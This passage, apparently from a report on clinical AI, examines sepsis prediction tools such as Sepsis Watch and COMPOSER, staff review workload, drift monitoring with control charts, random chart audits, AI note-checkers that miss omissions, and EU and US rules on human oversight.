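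Sepsis Watch's model ranks patients well in another health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on the records of 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health's emergency departments in Ohio. The AUC was 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.177 to 0.252. The latter is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over every level of sensitivity, so most flags would have been false.

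The study tested the model on old records, without the nurse or the phone call. Summa would have to set those up itself. In STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025), a researcher named Weissman points out that live data come from different sources than old records, so IT teams must rebuild the feeds. Duke's original project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees, and a community hospital may not have that many hours to spare.

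There is little evidence that Sepsis Watch helps patients. Before it started, 50.9% of Duke's emergency patients with sepsis got antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. DIHI, the Duke institute that developed the system, claims on its *Sepsis Watch* page that compliance with the three-hour bundle doubled during the pilot, compared with the previous two years' average. Compliance can't have doubled from 50.9%, so the claim must rest on a different, lower official figure, which the page doesn't give. The registered evaluation, copied on MedPath, enrolled 32,003 patients in a single group, with bundle completion as its main outcome. Without a comparison group, even a large improvement could have other causes. In 2024, a San Diego team reviewing the field still knew of no published patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch.

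### A model that can decline to give a score

UC San Diego's model, COMPOSER, also predicts sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and medical history. Unusually, before making a prediction, it checks whether the patient resembles those in its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes this procedure, called conformal prediction.

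The software condenses the patient's data into a shorter list of numbers and compares it with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the new patient is similar enough to the stored examples, at a confidence level the designers chose, the model calculates a risk. Otherwise it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction for that hour. This can happen when someone mistypes a pulse, when blood results are missing, or when the original hospitals rarely saw that kind of patient.

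In the emergency department data, COMPOSER gave no score for 14% to 16% of the hourly readings from patients without sepsis and 7% to 10% of those from patients approaching sepsis. Because readings were hourly, most septic patients still had a score at some point. In a typical test group, about 1% of them had no score for any relevant reading. At a second hospital's emergency department, COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network using the same inputs. Withholding scores therefore seems to remove many more false alarms than true ones.

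It is less clear how abstaining helps the nurse. In San Diego the alert appears only if a score passes the threshold, so a patient labelled indeterminate apparently looks the same to her as a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggest separating the reasons for abstaining, so that missing data could prompt staff to order the missing tests. That would be an improvement, because if the woman with diabetes has no score while her blood results are pending, a blank screen may falsely reassure her nurse, whereas "not assessed: no blood count" would show what is missing.

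### Fewer deaths in San Diego, for uncertain reasons

In December 2022, UC San Diego began using COMPOSER, a sepsis alert system, in two emergency departments. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose risk score is above the threshold, a warning shows the main reasons for the score and a choice of responses: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". A nurse who chooses the last can message the doctor from the same window.

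In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the alert was launched with 1,152 from the five months after. They used the earlier months to forecast what would have happened without the alert, allowing for season, crowding, Covid, age and how ill the patients were.

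| | Before the alert | Forecast without it | Observed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Treatment bundle completed | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The difference between forecast and observed deaths is 1.9 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives in five months. More than half of this estimated benefit depends on the forecast that the death rate would have risen to 11.4%. The observed drop from the earlier rate was only 0.8 points. The forecast is reasonable, because most of the five months were in winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse.

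Bundle completion rose at both hospitals, but mortality fell significantly at only one, which mostly serves poorer patients. If faster treatment explains the lower mortality, it would be expected to help at both. With so few deaths, the difference between the hospitals could be due to chance.

As in the study by Cull and colleagues, extra mild cases could also have lowered the death rate. The departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the launch and 7.9 afterwards. However, the patients' organ function, lactate levels and other illnesses were nearly the same in both periods, which counts against this explanation. The increase may also be seasonal, since infections are more common in winter.

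No hospital ran without the alert at the same time, so the study can't separate the model's effect from that of the training, the extra attention to sepsis or anything else that changed that winter. It also didn't cover people without sepsis who may have got unnecessary antibiotics. Patients whose nurses chose to notify the doctor got antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with typical health problems, the estimated wait was 7.7 hours if the nurse notified the doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who looked most ill, and doctors would have treated those patients first anyway.

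The results are encouraging and stronger than any available for Sepsis Watch. A trial that introduced the alert at randomly chosen hospitals would show whether they are reliable.

### A language model for the uncertain scores

UC San Diego has since added a language model that reads the notes of patients whose COMPOSER scores, which run from 0 to 1, fall in an uncertain middle range. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) explain how the scores determine which patients' notes the model reads in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*.

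| COMPOSER score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | The alert fires without the language model |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | The language model reads the notes, and the result decides |
| Below 0.5 | No alert |

The language model (Mixtral 8x7B, running inside the hospital's secure system) checks for about 50 signs and symptoms, three times each, and the software keeps the majority answer. A separate calculator then uses these findings to rank 19 possible diagnoses, including heart failure, pancreatitis and other illnesses that resemble sepsis. The alert fires if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. When the researchers instead asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, sensitivity dropped to 34%.

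In a silent run on 754 visits, sensitivity stayed at 70.8% while the positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2%. Both numbers are probably too high. The researchers included only patients who had scored above 0.5 at least once, so patients with sepsis whom COMPOSER never scored that high couldn't count as misses. They also counted a hit if sepsis was among the five most likely conditions, but a false alarm only if it ranked first, so an alert for a patient without sepsis might not count as a false alarm. Doctors on the team reviewed 50 false alarms and found that 31 were for patients with a suspected bacterial infection, so many of these alerts were still worth checking.

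The system went live in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the next eight months with the 20 months before the launch. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of alerts, down from 25–30%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140.4 to 112.1 minutes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the abstract claims only that antibiotics weren't delayed.

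The lower rejection rate could mean that the alerts improved or that clinicians became more willing to accept them. Nobody checked the clinicians' answers against the patients' final diagnoses, so it is unclear which. The workload may also have grown. The abstract's counts work out to about 127 alerts a month before the change and 247 after it, so clinicians probably rejected more alerts even though they rejected a smaller share. But Boussina and colleagues reported 235 alerts a month in the first five months, so the two papers must count alerts differently, and the apparent doubling may not be real.

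### Design choices and the evidence for them

Hospitals designing a human review step have little evidence beyond individual examples like these. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reviewed studies up to May 2025 and found them too varied in design, setting and outcome to pool. No study seems to have tested the separate effect of any of the following choices in a live emergency department.

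Duke's nurse sees the colour of the card before she opens the chart, so her review starts from the model's answer. The doctor's judgement is more independent, because she has often examined the patient before the nurse calls. What the nurse says first therefore matters. One nurse described starting the call by saying that the patient had come up as high risk, then listing the tests already done and asking whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. The nurse could instead ask what the doctor thinks is wrong and mention the score afterwards. Cırıl and colleagues used that order with their chest X-rays, although they didn't compare it with the reverse.

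**A named reviewer.** At Duke, staff always know who holds the tablet, and the team made the record show which doctor to call for each patient. The move from the charge nurse to the bedside nurse is modest evidence that a message should go to the person who will act on it. San Diego chose bedside nurses because they open their patients' charts often, whereas an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right chart for hours. Nurses there left only 5.9% of alerts unanswered. But an answer doesn't prove a careful review, and each answer mutes the alert. If the woman's nurse chooses "no infection suspected" at 9 p.m., the alert stays off until 5 a.m.

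**Reviewing only uncertain or disputed cases** saves the most time, but it depends on recognising which cases are uncertain. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested whether agreement between two language models could do this for 300 messages patients had sent to a health website. Agreement was reliable when both models chose self-care, but not when both chose urgent review by a clinician. Nearly half of the messages were self-care cases and only an eighth needed urgent review, which made agreement on self-care more likely to be correct. An emergency department has a different mix of cases and would need to test agreement on its own patients.

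Duke also saves time by dropping calls about patients in whom the physician has ruled out sepsis. But a second look could help most when the alert conflicts with the physician's diagnosis, as when the model flags the woman and her doctor has blamed dehydration. It would be safer to drop only the calls about patients already on treatment.

San Diego's alert lists the model's main reasons, and its language model gives a short justification for each symptom it reports. Duke gave explanations a low priority and relied on the nurse to read the chart. Experiments with explanations have been disappointing, but warnings about unusual patients may work better. Shashikumar and colleagues cite a study in which people corrected a model's mistakes better when they saw a message that the case was an outlier. The most useful display for the reviewer is probably the original measurement with its time, or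 the sentence from the note, because she can check either with the bedside nurse.

A nurse who suspects sepsis needs a quick way to reach somebody who can order treatment. Duke uses the phone, San Diego uses a chat window, and the children's departments in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* call a short team meeting. Escalating is harder when the doctor has said no and the nurse is still worried. Duke's nurses found this difficult, partly because they had hardly worked with the emergency physicians before. One thought that telling the physicians to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". A standing rule could help. It might require a second doctor to examine the patient, or the bedside nurse to repeat the vital signs within 30 minutes and call back.

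### The patients nobody reviews

A reviewer who sees only flagged patients can dismiss false alarms but can't catch patients the system fails to flag. One Duke physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Even an excellent nurse would have missed them, because no alert prompted her to open their charts.

Duke's black cards are a partial safeguard because they depend on fixed criteria rather than the model's prediction. On an average day, they accounted for about 14 of the 21 flagged patients. If the model underestimates the woman's risk, she will still get a black card once her recorded measurements meet the criteria. But by then she already has sepsis, so the early warning is lost, and she won't get a black card at all if nobody has taken the measurements. Finding the remaining misses requires checking a sample of patients who were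 never flagged.

### An hour of review a day, or three

Review takes staff time, which a department can estimate before it starts.

Review time = patients per day × share flagged × minutes per review

Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day, the tool flags 5% of them, and each review takes six minutes. That is 10 reviews, or one hour a day. If the tool flags 15% instead, there are 30 reviews, which take three hours.

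| Share flagged | Reviews per day | Time needed | Time per patient if staff still have one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 10.5% (about Duke's rate) | 21 | 2 hours 6 minutes | just under 3 minutes |
| 15% | 30 | 3 hours | 2 minutes |

If the rate triples and nobody adds staff, the reviewer must either spend two minutes on each patient or leave 20 of the 30 unreviewed. Two minutes may be enough to glance at the vital signs but is hardly enough to read the notes and phone a doctor. The doctors would also get up to 30 calls a day instead of 10.

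Daily totals don't show how many alerts arrive in the busiest hours. Duke agreed on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. At six minutes each, four alerts take 24 minutes, which leaves the nurse time for other patients. Twelve alerts would take 72 minutes, so the nurse would fall further behind each hour the rush lasted, and the last patient on the list might wait longer than they would have without the tool.

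The right response depends on why the rate has tripled. If the hospital lowered the threshold on purpose, the extra reviews may be worth the time. Suppose three of the original 10 flagged patients had sepsis, and five of the 30 do now. A nurse then finds two more patients with two more hours of work, which is a good use of the time if the department has a nurse available. If a software update has started to record temperatures in the wrong unit, the nurse may find no additional patients in those two hours, and the hospital should fix the data instead.

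The easiest solution is to raise the threshold until the work fits into an hour again, but the tool will then miss more patients with sepsis. Duke set its threshold partly by how many alerts one nurse could handle. That was sensible, since a review doesn't protect patients if staff can't keep up with it, but it means that the number of missed patients depends partly on staffing. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore see the estimated number of missed patients alongside the hours saved.

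## Audits and monitoring after a tool goes live

The number of alerts can rise sharply within weeks, even if nobody changes the software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic sepsis model's alerts on all wards as Covid arrived in early 2020. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first Covid patient to 21% three weeks after. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

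The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain the higher share. The study didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

No single clinician could have seen this change. A nurse with five patients had about a 38% chance of seeing at least one alert on a given day before Covid and a 69% chance afterwards, so alerts were routine in both periods. The nurse also didn't know the figures for other wards. But nurses as a group did notice the burden, and Karandeep Singh said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that they reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid admission.

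After changes in November 2025 to Connect Care, the shared patient record system in Alberta, Canada, its sepsis alert for emergency and urgent care doctors fired too often and for the wrong patients. According to Connect Care's *ED/UCC Adult Sepsis OPA Improvements* (2026), a review following staff feedback found that doctors were habitually dismissing the alert without acting on it, which caused it to keep firing. The fix came on 7 July 2026, more than seven months after the changes. The alert no longer interrupts doctors or stops them from leaving the chart. None of the listed improvements changes which patients trigger it, so it may still be wrong as often as before.

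It is unclear from the notice whether this alert uses AI or fixed rules, but the same problem could happen with either. A weekly count of dismissals would probably have exposed it before Christmas.

### What makes a tool drift

Drift has several causes, and different people are in a position to notice each one first.

| What changes | Example | Earliest sign | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients | An epidemic, or a merger with another hospital | A different share of patients flagged | Whoever counts alerts for the whole department |
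| Clinical practice | Nurses record vital signs later in the visit | Measurements reach the tool later or less often | The data team, or a charge nurse who knows about the new routine |
| A data field | The laboratory system renames "lactate" | The value is suddenly missing from every score | The data team, on the same day |
| The supplier's model | A new version of a language model | Stored test cases get different answers | The supplier before release, the hospital at its next test |

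Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes how two changes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston made its algorithms less accurate. In 2015, the hospital switched to a new set of diagnosis codes, which affected how its records tracked risk factors for sepsis. It then acquired several hospitals, whose suburban patients differed from its own.

Slower changes are harder to notice. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One of them, a sepsis alert in the emergency department and on the wards, had an AUC of 0.80 before launch, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that.

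The alert's calibration deteriorated sooner. A tool is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients it rates at 20% risk turn out to have the condition. The calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months and later to 0.69. On the usual reading of the later figures, a displayed risk of 80% meant a true risk of about 63%, and a displayed 5% meant about 8%. The alert still ranked patients fairly well, so a hospital that checked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have thought little was wrong.

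Missing and late data were much more closely associated with this decline than changes in patients' age or sex were. The gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. How often staff acknowledged or overrode the alert showed almost no association with calibration, so a steady override rate is poor evidence that a tool still works. This observational study of four anonymous systems at one organisation can't prove that missing data caused the decline. The association is still a good reason to watch the data closely, because a hospital can count missing values immediately, whereas a reliable sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days to appear in these records.

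When a supplier updates a tool, the hospital's own data may not record the change. The three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues audited gave no version identifier, so a hospital using one couldn't tell from the product whether last month's notes came from the same model as today's.

### Silent running before launch and after an update

Running a tool silently, with its scores hidden from staff, catches problems that a test on old records can miss. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a tool for predicting genetic test results. Its developers carefully matched the historical data fields to the live ones but still found differences once the model was running.

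According to *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, a silent phase can test whether the data are available and arrive in time, whether the risk estimates are well calibrated, and how many alerts staff would get. It can't test how staff will respond to those alerts.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that how long an evaluation must last depends on how common the condition is and how far ahead the tool predicts. Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day, 3% of whom have sepsis. It will see 100 septic patients in about 17 days. If the tool flags 60 of them, its true sensitivity is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. For a condition that affects one patient in 2,000, the same department would need almost three years to see 100 cases.

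Silent running is just as useful when a supplier releases a new version. The hospital can keep using the old version while the new one runs silently, then review the cases where the two disagree. After the switch, it can keep the old version running in the background, as the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study did with the Epic model. Staff then have a comparison if the new version starts to perform poorly.

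### Counting inputs and alerts every week

Once the tool is live, somebody should record a few numbers at fixed intervals:

1. the share of scores calculated without each important input, such as temperature, blood count or lactate
2. the typical delay between a measurement and its arrival in the tool
3. the number of patients scored and the share flagged
4. the share of alerts that staff dismissed or left unanswered.

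Suppose the laboratory renames its lactate field on a Tuesday night. The sepsis model finds nothing under the old name, so it treats lactate as missing and keeps producing scores. On Wednesday the 70-year-old woman with diabetes has a high lactate result, which her doctor can see in the record but the model can't use. Her score is too low and no alert fires. Nothing on the screen looks unusual, but the first number on the list, the share of lactate values that are missing, has jumped from perhaps 40% to 100% overnight.

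These counts go up and down by chance, so staff can use a control chart to tell a real change from ordinary weekly variation. They plot the weekly figure, calculate its average over a stable period and draw limits three standard deviations above and below that average. The standard deviation measures how far weekly figures typically stray from their average. A point outside the limits calls for an investigation.

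The weekly figures from the 24 hospitals can be used to test the method. The limits below come from the eight weeks before the first Covid patients.

| Week starting | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight earlier weeks | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| Upper limit | – | 1,047 | 10.3% |
| Day 0 (first Covid patient) | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
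| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |

The share of patients flagged crossed its limit in the week starting on day 7. The number of alerts was slightly below average that week because patient numbers were falling, and it didn't cross its limit until two weeks later. A chart of the share would have given a warning at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts. A single hospital's figures vary more than the combined figures for 24 hospitals, so its limits would be wider and the warning might come later.

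A control chart shows that something has changed but not what, and some signals will be due to chance. With limits at three standard deviations, roughly one point in 370 will fall outside them by chance. A team that checks ten charts every day should therefore expect a false signal about every five weeks, which is manageable. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) call for hospitals to use formal statistical tests, with separate ones for changes in the data and for falling performance. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. Formal tests would be better than a chart judged by eye, but either would be better than no monitoring.

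### How many charts to read

Weekly counts can't show whether a patient without an alert should have had one. To find out, someone has to read the charts of unflagged patients. The reviewer must choose these charts at random, because picking memorable cases will turn up errors that staff already know about.

If one chart in 100 contains an error, the chance that a randomly chosen chart has no error is 0.99, and the chance that *n* such charts all have none is 0.99 to the power of *n*. A reviewer who checks 100 charts therefore has a 37% chance of finding no errors. She would need to check 299 charts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

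| True error rate | Charts needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* charts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 10% for 30 charts and 3% for 100. In a department with 200 visits a day, a 3% rate would mean six errors a day.

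Finding one error shows that errors happen but gives little indication of how often. Three errors in 299 charts would be compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.2% to 3%. Reviewers also miss errors, and one who recognises only 70% of them needs to check 427 charts instead of 299 for a 95% chance of spotting at least one when the true rate is 1 in 100.

A department can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as among unflagged patients whom doctors later admitted. It should still sample some charts from everyone else, because that group includes patients wrongly sent home. In Houston, 2.3% of patients without an Epic alert had sepsis by the study's definition, so reviewing 129 of their charts at random would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

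### Patients who come back, and staff who complain

Departments can also review the records of every patient who returned within three days and was admitted, and of every patient who was triaged as low urgency but went to intensive care. Reviewing these cases finds far more errors per hour of reading than reviewing a random sample. It can't give an error rate, because it leaves out patients who recovered despite the mistake, died at home or went elsewhere. The woman in the example collapsed two days after discharge and went to another hospital, so she would be included only if the two hospitals share records.

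For each returning patient, the reviewer should reconstruct the score, suggested level or draft note that staff saw at the first visit, with its time and software version. The hospital therefore has to store the tool's original output, because scores change as results arrive and drafts disappear once a doctor has edited them.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring generative AI. Complaints did expose the problem in Michigan and Alberta, and they work well for tools that bother people. But nobody complains about an alert that never appeared, so a department that relies on complaints will mostly hear about false alarms and may respond by making the tool alert less often.

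A useful report takes a nurse less than a minute. It should give the patient, the time, what the screen showed and what the nurse thought was wrong. Someone should reply, since nurses who never hear back will probably stop reporting.

### When a correct alert looks false in the record

Suppose the sepsis alert fires for the woman with diabetes while her organs are still working normally. Her doctor agrees and gives antibiotics within half an hour, and she recovers without any organ starting to fail. Because she never meets the formal criteria for sepsis, a later audit counts the alert as false, even though it may have saved her life.

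If a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without early treatment, its actual positive predictive value is 40%. If staff prevent sepsis in 15 of them, the record shows only 25 cases and the figure drops to 25%. The tool therefore looks less accurate when staff respond well. If the hospital reacts by raising the alert threshold, it will lose some of the alerts that were helping. If it instead retrains the model on these records, the model will learn to rate patients like those 15 as low risk.

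The opposite error is also possible, as with the Epic model, when an alert prompts orders that count as evidence of sepsis. Which error is larger depends on how the hospital defines sepsis and how its doctors respond to alerts. None of the studies of live alerts discussed here measured either error directly.

Reviewers can avoid much of the problem by reading the chart only up to the moment of the alert and judging whether a careful clinician should have examined the patient for sepsis at that point. That judgment doesn't depend on the effect of treatment. Results from silent running also help, because no one could act on those alerts. The most reliable method would be to withhold alerts for a small, randomly chosen group of patients. This is hard to justify if the hospital believes the alert prevents deaths, but easier while the benefit is uncertain, as it still is for most of these tools.

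### Deciding in advance when to switch it off

Wong and colleagues conclude from the Covid episode that health systems must be able to assess and disable AI alerts quickly. This is difficult to improvise in an emergency department, where night staff may not know who is allowed to turn the tool off and the people who bought it may want to wait for more evidence. A rule written before launch that states who can turn the tool off, and when, avoids these delays. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which advises laboratories that examine tissue samples, recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, a named person who approves each update and a plan for returning to the previous version.

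The thresholds in this example are illustrative, and each department would have to set its own.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The share of patients flagged leaves its control limits | Review 20 recent alerts within two days |
| An important input is missing twice as often as usual | The data team investigates the same day |
| An important input is missing from most scores | Suspend the tool at once |
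| The tool makes a dangerous error that staff can reproduce | Suspend the tool until someone has found the cause |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to the old version, or suspend the tool and test the new one silently |

When the tool is off, the screen has to show this, or staff may take the absence of alerts to mean that no patients need urgent attention. Patients also lose any benefit the tool was providing, so the suspension rule should specify a replacement, such as an extra check of vital signs for patients over 65 who have waited an hour.

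Staff must also be able to work without the tool. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that a faulty tool will be harder to take offline if people lose their skills, and recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. A triage desk could run one shift a month without the tool, which would also provide fresh data on how well nurses do alone.

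Retraining is sometimes the wrong response to drift. If the laboratory has renamed a field, for example, the data team should reconnect it. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that too much retraining can make a model unstable, while too little lets its performance decay. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* advises checking the model's performance again after any repair, even one that only changes a threshold or the way data reach the model.

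### Monitoring one ability across several tools

Hospitals use the same language model for many tasks, and each task may produce too few error reports to reveal a pattern. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which tracks the abilities that these tasks share, such as summarising, instead of tracking each task separately.

Their example is a hospital that uses a model for visit notes, summaries of hospital stays and discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that facts go missing whenever the input exceeds a certain length, and one change to how it prepares the text fixes all three.

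Pooling reports across tools makes it easier to tell a real increase from chance. Suppose each of the three tools normally gets two such reports a month, and this month each gets five. Chance alone would produce five or more reports for any one tool about once in 19 months, but it would produce 15 or more across all three, instead of the usual six, only about once in 700 months.

Kellogg and colleagues also argue that the usual idea of drift fits language models poorly. A sepsis model gets worse as patients come to differ from those it learned from, but nobody trained the language model on a particular hospital's patients. Its errors depend more on the instructions, the length and style of the input, and updates that the supplier may not announce. A hospital can detect such updates by storing a set of test cases, including the pairs that differ by a single phrase, and running them every week.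 If the answers change more than they do between repeated runs of the same version, the software has probably changed.

The proposal seems sensible, but it is untested, and the hospital in the example is imaginary. If only the emergency handover summaries get worse, pooling them with two tools that still work well will make the decline harder to detect. The authors accept that the riskiest uses will still need their own monitoring, and a department should probably count handovers among those uses.

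### AI checkers that overlook what is missing

No hospital can have people reread every AI-written note, so Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen the notes and people review the ones it flags. They add that the screening models need testing too. Early results on how well these models catch omissions are poor.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes from consultations in primary and outpatient care. Each pair had a complete note and a copy with one error. The researchers removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. They gave AI checkers the consultation transcript and asked them to score each note. They tested eight simple designs, which varied what the checker was told to look for, how it answered and how many times it was asked.

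The eight checkers ranked the flawed note below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Chance would give 50%. In real use there is no complete version for comparison, and none of the checkers could reliably detect an omission in a single note without raising too many false alarms.

Adding votes or rewording the instructions mostly made the checkers flag more notes of both kinds, or fewer of both. Changing the task helped. A checker asked whether anything is missing has no text to examine. If it first lists the facts in the transcript, it can then answer yes or no to whether each one appears in the note. The researchers tested two ways of doing this.

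| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Cost per note | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple scoring design | 8.3% | 6.5% | – | A score |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its importance |
| One long prompt that lists, then checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

Even the better detector missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both detectors almost always failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an allergy left out of the allergy section but mentioned in the plan. Such omissions are less serious, but they can still mislead someone who reads only one section.

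The thresholds didn't transfer to real products either. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the long prompt flagged 44.2% of those that an earlier review had cleared, though some of these probably did contain errors, because that review was strict about what it counted. After the researchers reset the threshold on these notes, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. If 150 of a hospital's 1,000 notes had an omission, it would catch about 48 of them, miss 102 and raise 44 false alarms, for about $46. It is worth running at that price, provided nobody treats an unflagged note as checked.

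The researchers' commercial interest in AI evaluation is a reason for caution here too, although one of the weak checkers belonged to their own company. They created the omissions themselves, and no outside clinician has confirmed that each would count as a documentation failure. They also note that doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues caught only a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, so a busy human reader may do no better than the checkers.

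This kind of checker could miss the error in the note for the woman with diabetes, because it takes its list of facts from the transcript. If the monitor alarm drowned out "the blood thinner", those words would be missing from the transcript, and the note would match it perfectly. Only a source outside the recording, such as her pharmacy records, would reveal the error.

### What it costs, and whether a small hospital can do it

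The reading and counting might take a department only about two hours a week. Reading 300 random charts a year at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Half an hour a week for the counts adds 26 hours, and reviewing two returning patients a week at 15 minutes each adds another 26, for a total of 102 hours a year. This excludes the technical work of extracting the numbers and storing the tool's output, which may well take longer.

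A small hospital can reasonably object that it has nobody to do that work. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise for routine monitoring, and that regulators encourage monitoring without specifying how to do it. Small departments also accumulate cases slowly. A department with 40 patients a day, 3% of them septic, needs almost three months to see 100 cases of sepsis, and the software may have changed again by then.

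The supplier should handle the technical side of monitoring. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* assigns monitoring of drift and system stability to the developer, and leaves the hospital to judge whether the tool is safe in its own workflow. A hospital can put this in the contract by requiring a visible version number, notice before any update, and a monthly report of missing inputs and alert counts. The supplier benefits when the results look good, so the hospital should still review a random sample of its own charts.

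Hospitals that use the same tool can also combine their findings. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that institutions monitor tools together without exchanging patient data or models, although they would have to log their use of AI in the same format. If ten small departments each review 30 charts, they have 300 in total, which is enough to find a fault in the software they share. It is not enough to find a fault caused by a renamed data field at a single site, so each department still has to monitor its own inputs.

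If a hospital can't manage even that, it has a good case for leaving the tool off, or for using it only where staff can check each answer on the spot. Leaving it off also carries risk, since nurses and doctors miss sepsis and under-triage patients too. The random charts are worth reading with or without AI because they show how often the department overlooks a sick patient.

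## What EU and US rules require of human oversight

Hospitals mostly choose for themselves whether to adopt the audits and stop rules described so far. In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of them mandatory for emergency triage tools, but not before December 2027. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical software rather than the hospitals that use it. It does not regulate some software because clinicians can check it, but neither the US nor the EU approach ensures that nurses have time to check.

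### Emergency triage on the EU's high-risk list

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside assessment. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

Point 5(d) of Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching ambulances, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The grammar is poor, and a supplier could try to argue that the entry covers only triage before patients reach the hospital. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, interprets it as covering the triage of emergency patients, which is the more natural reading. A tool like the one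 at the Yale departments would therefore very likely be high-risk in Europe. A sepsis alert isn't obviously a triage system, so it would more probably qualify as a medical device.

A supplier can't avoid the high-risk label by pointing out that a nurse makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. The Act exempts some tools, such as those that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but adding a human reviewer isn't enough to qualify. Systems that profile people can't be exempted, and a tool that predicts a patient's chance of intensive care from her age and illnesses probably does profile her.

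The draft also treats linked programs as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. If an AI scribe's note goes directly into a triage model, the pair could be high-risk even though the scribe alone would not be.

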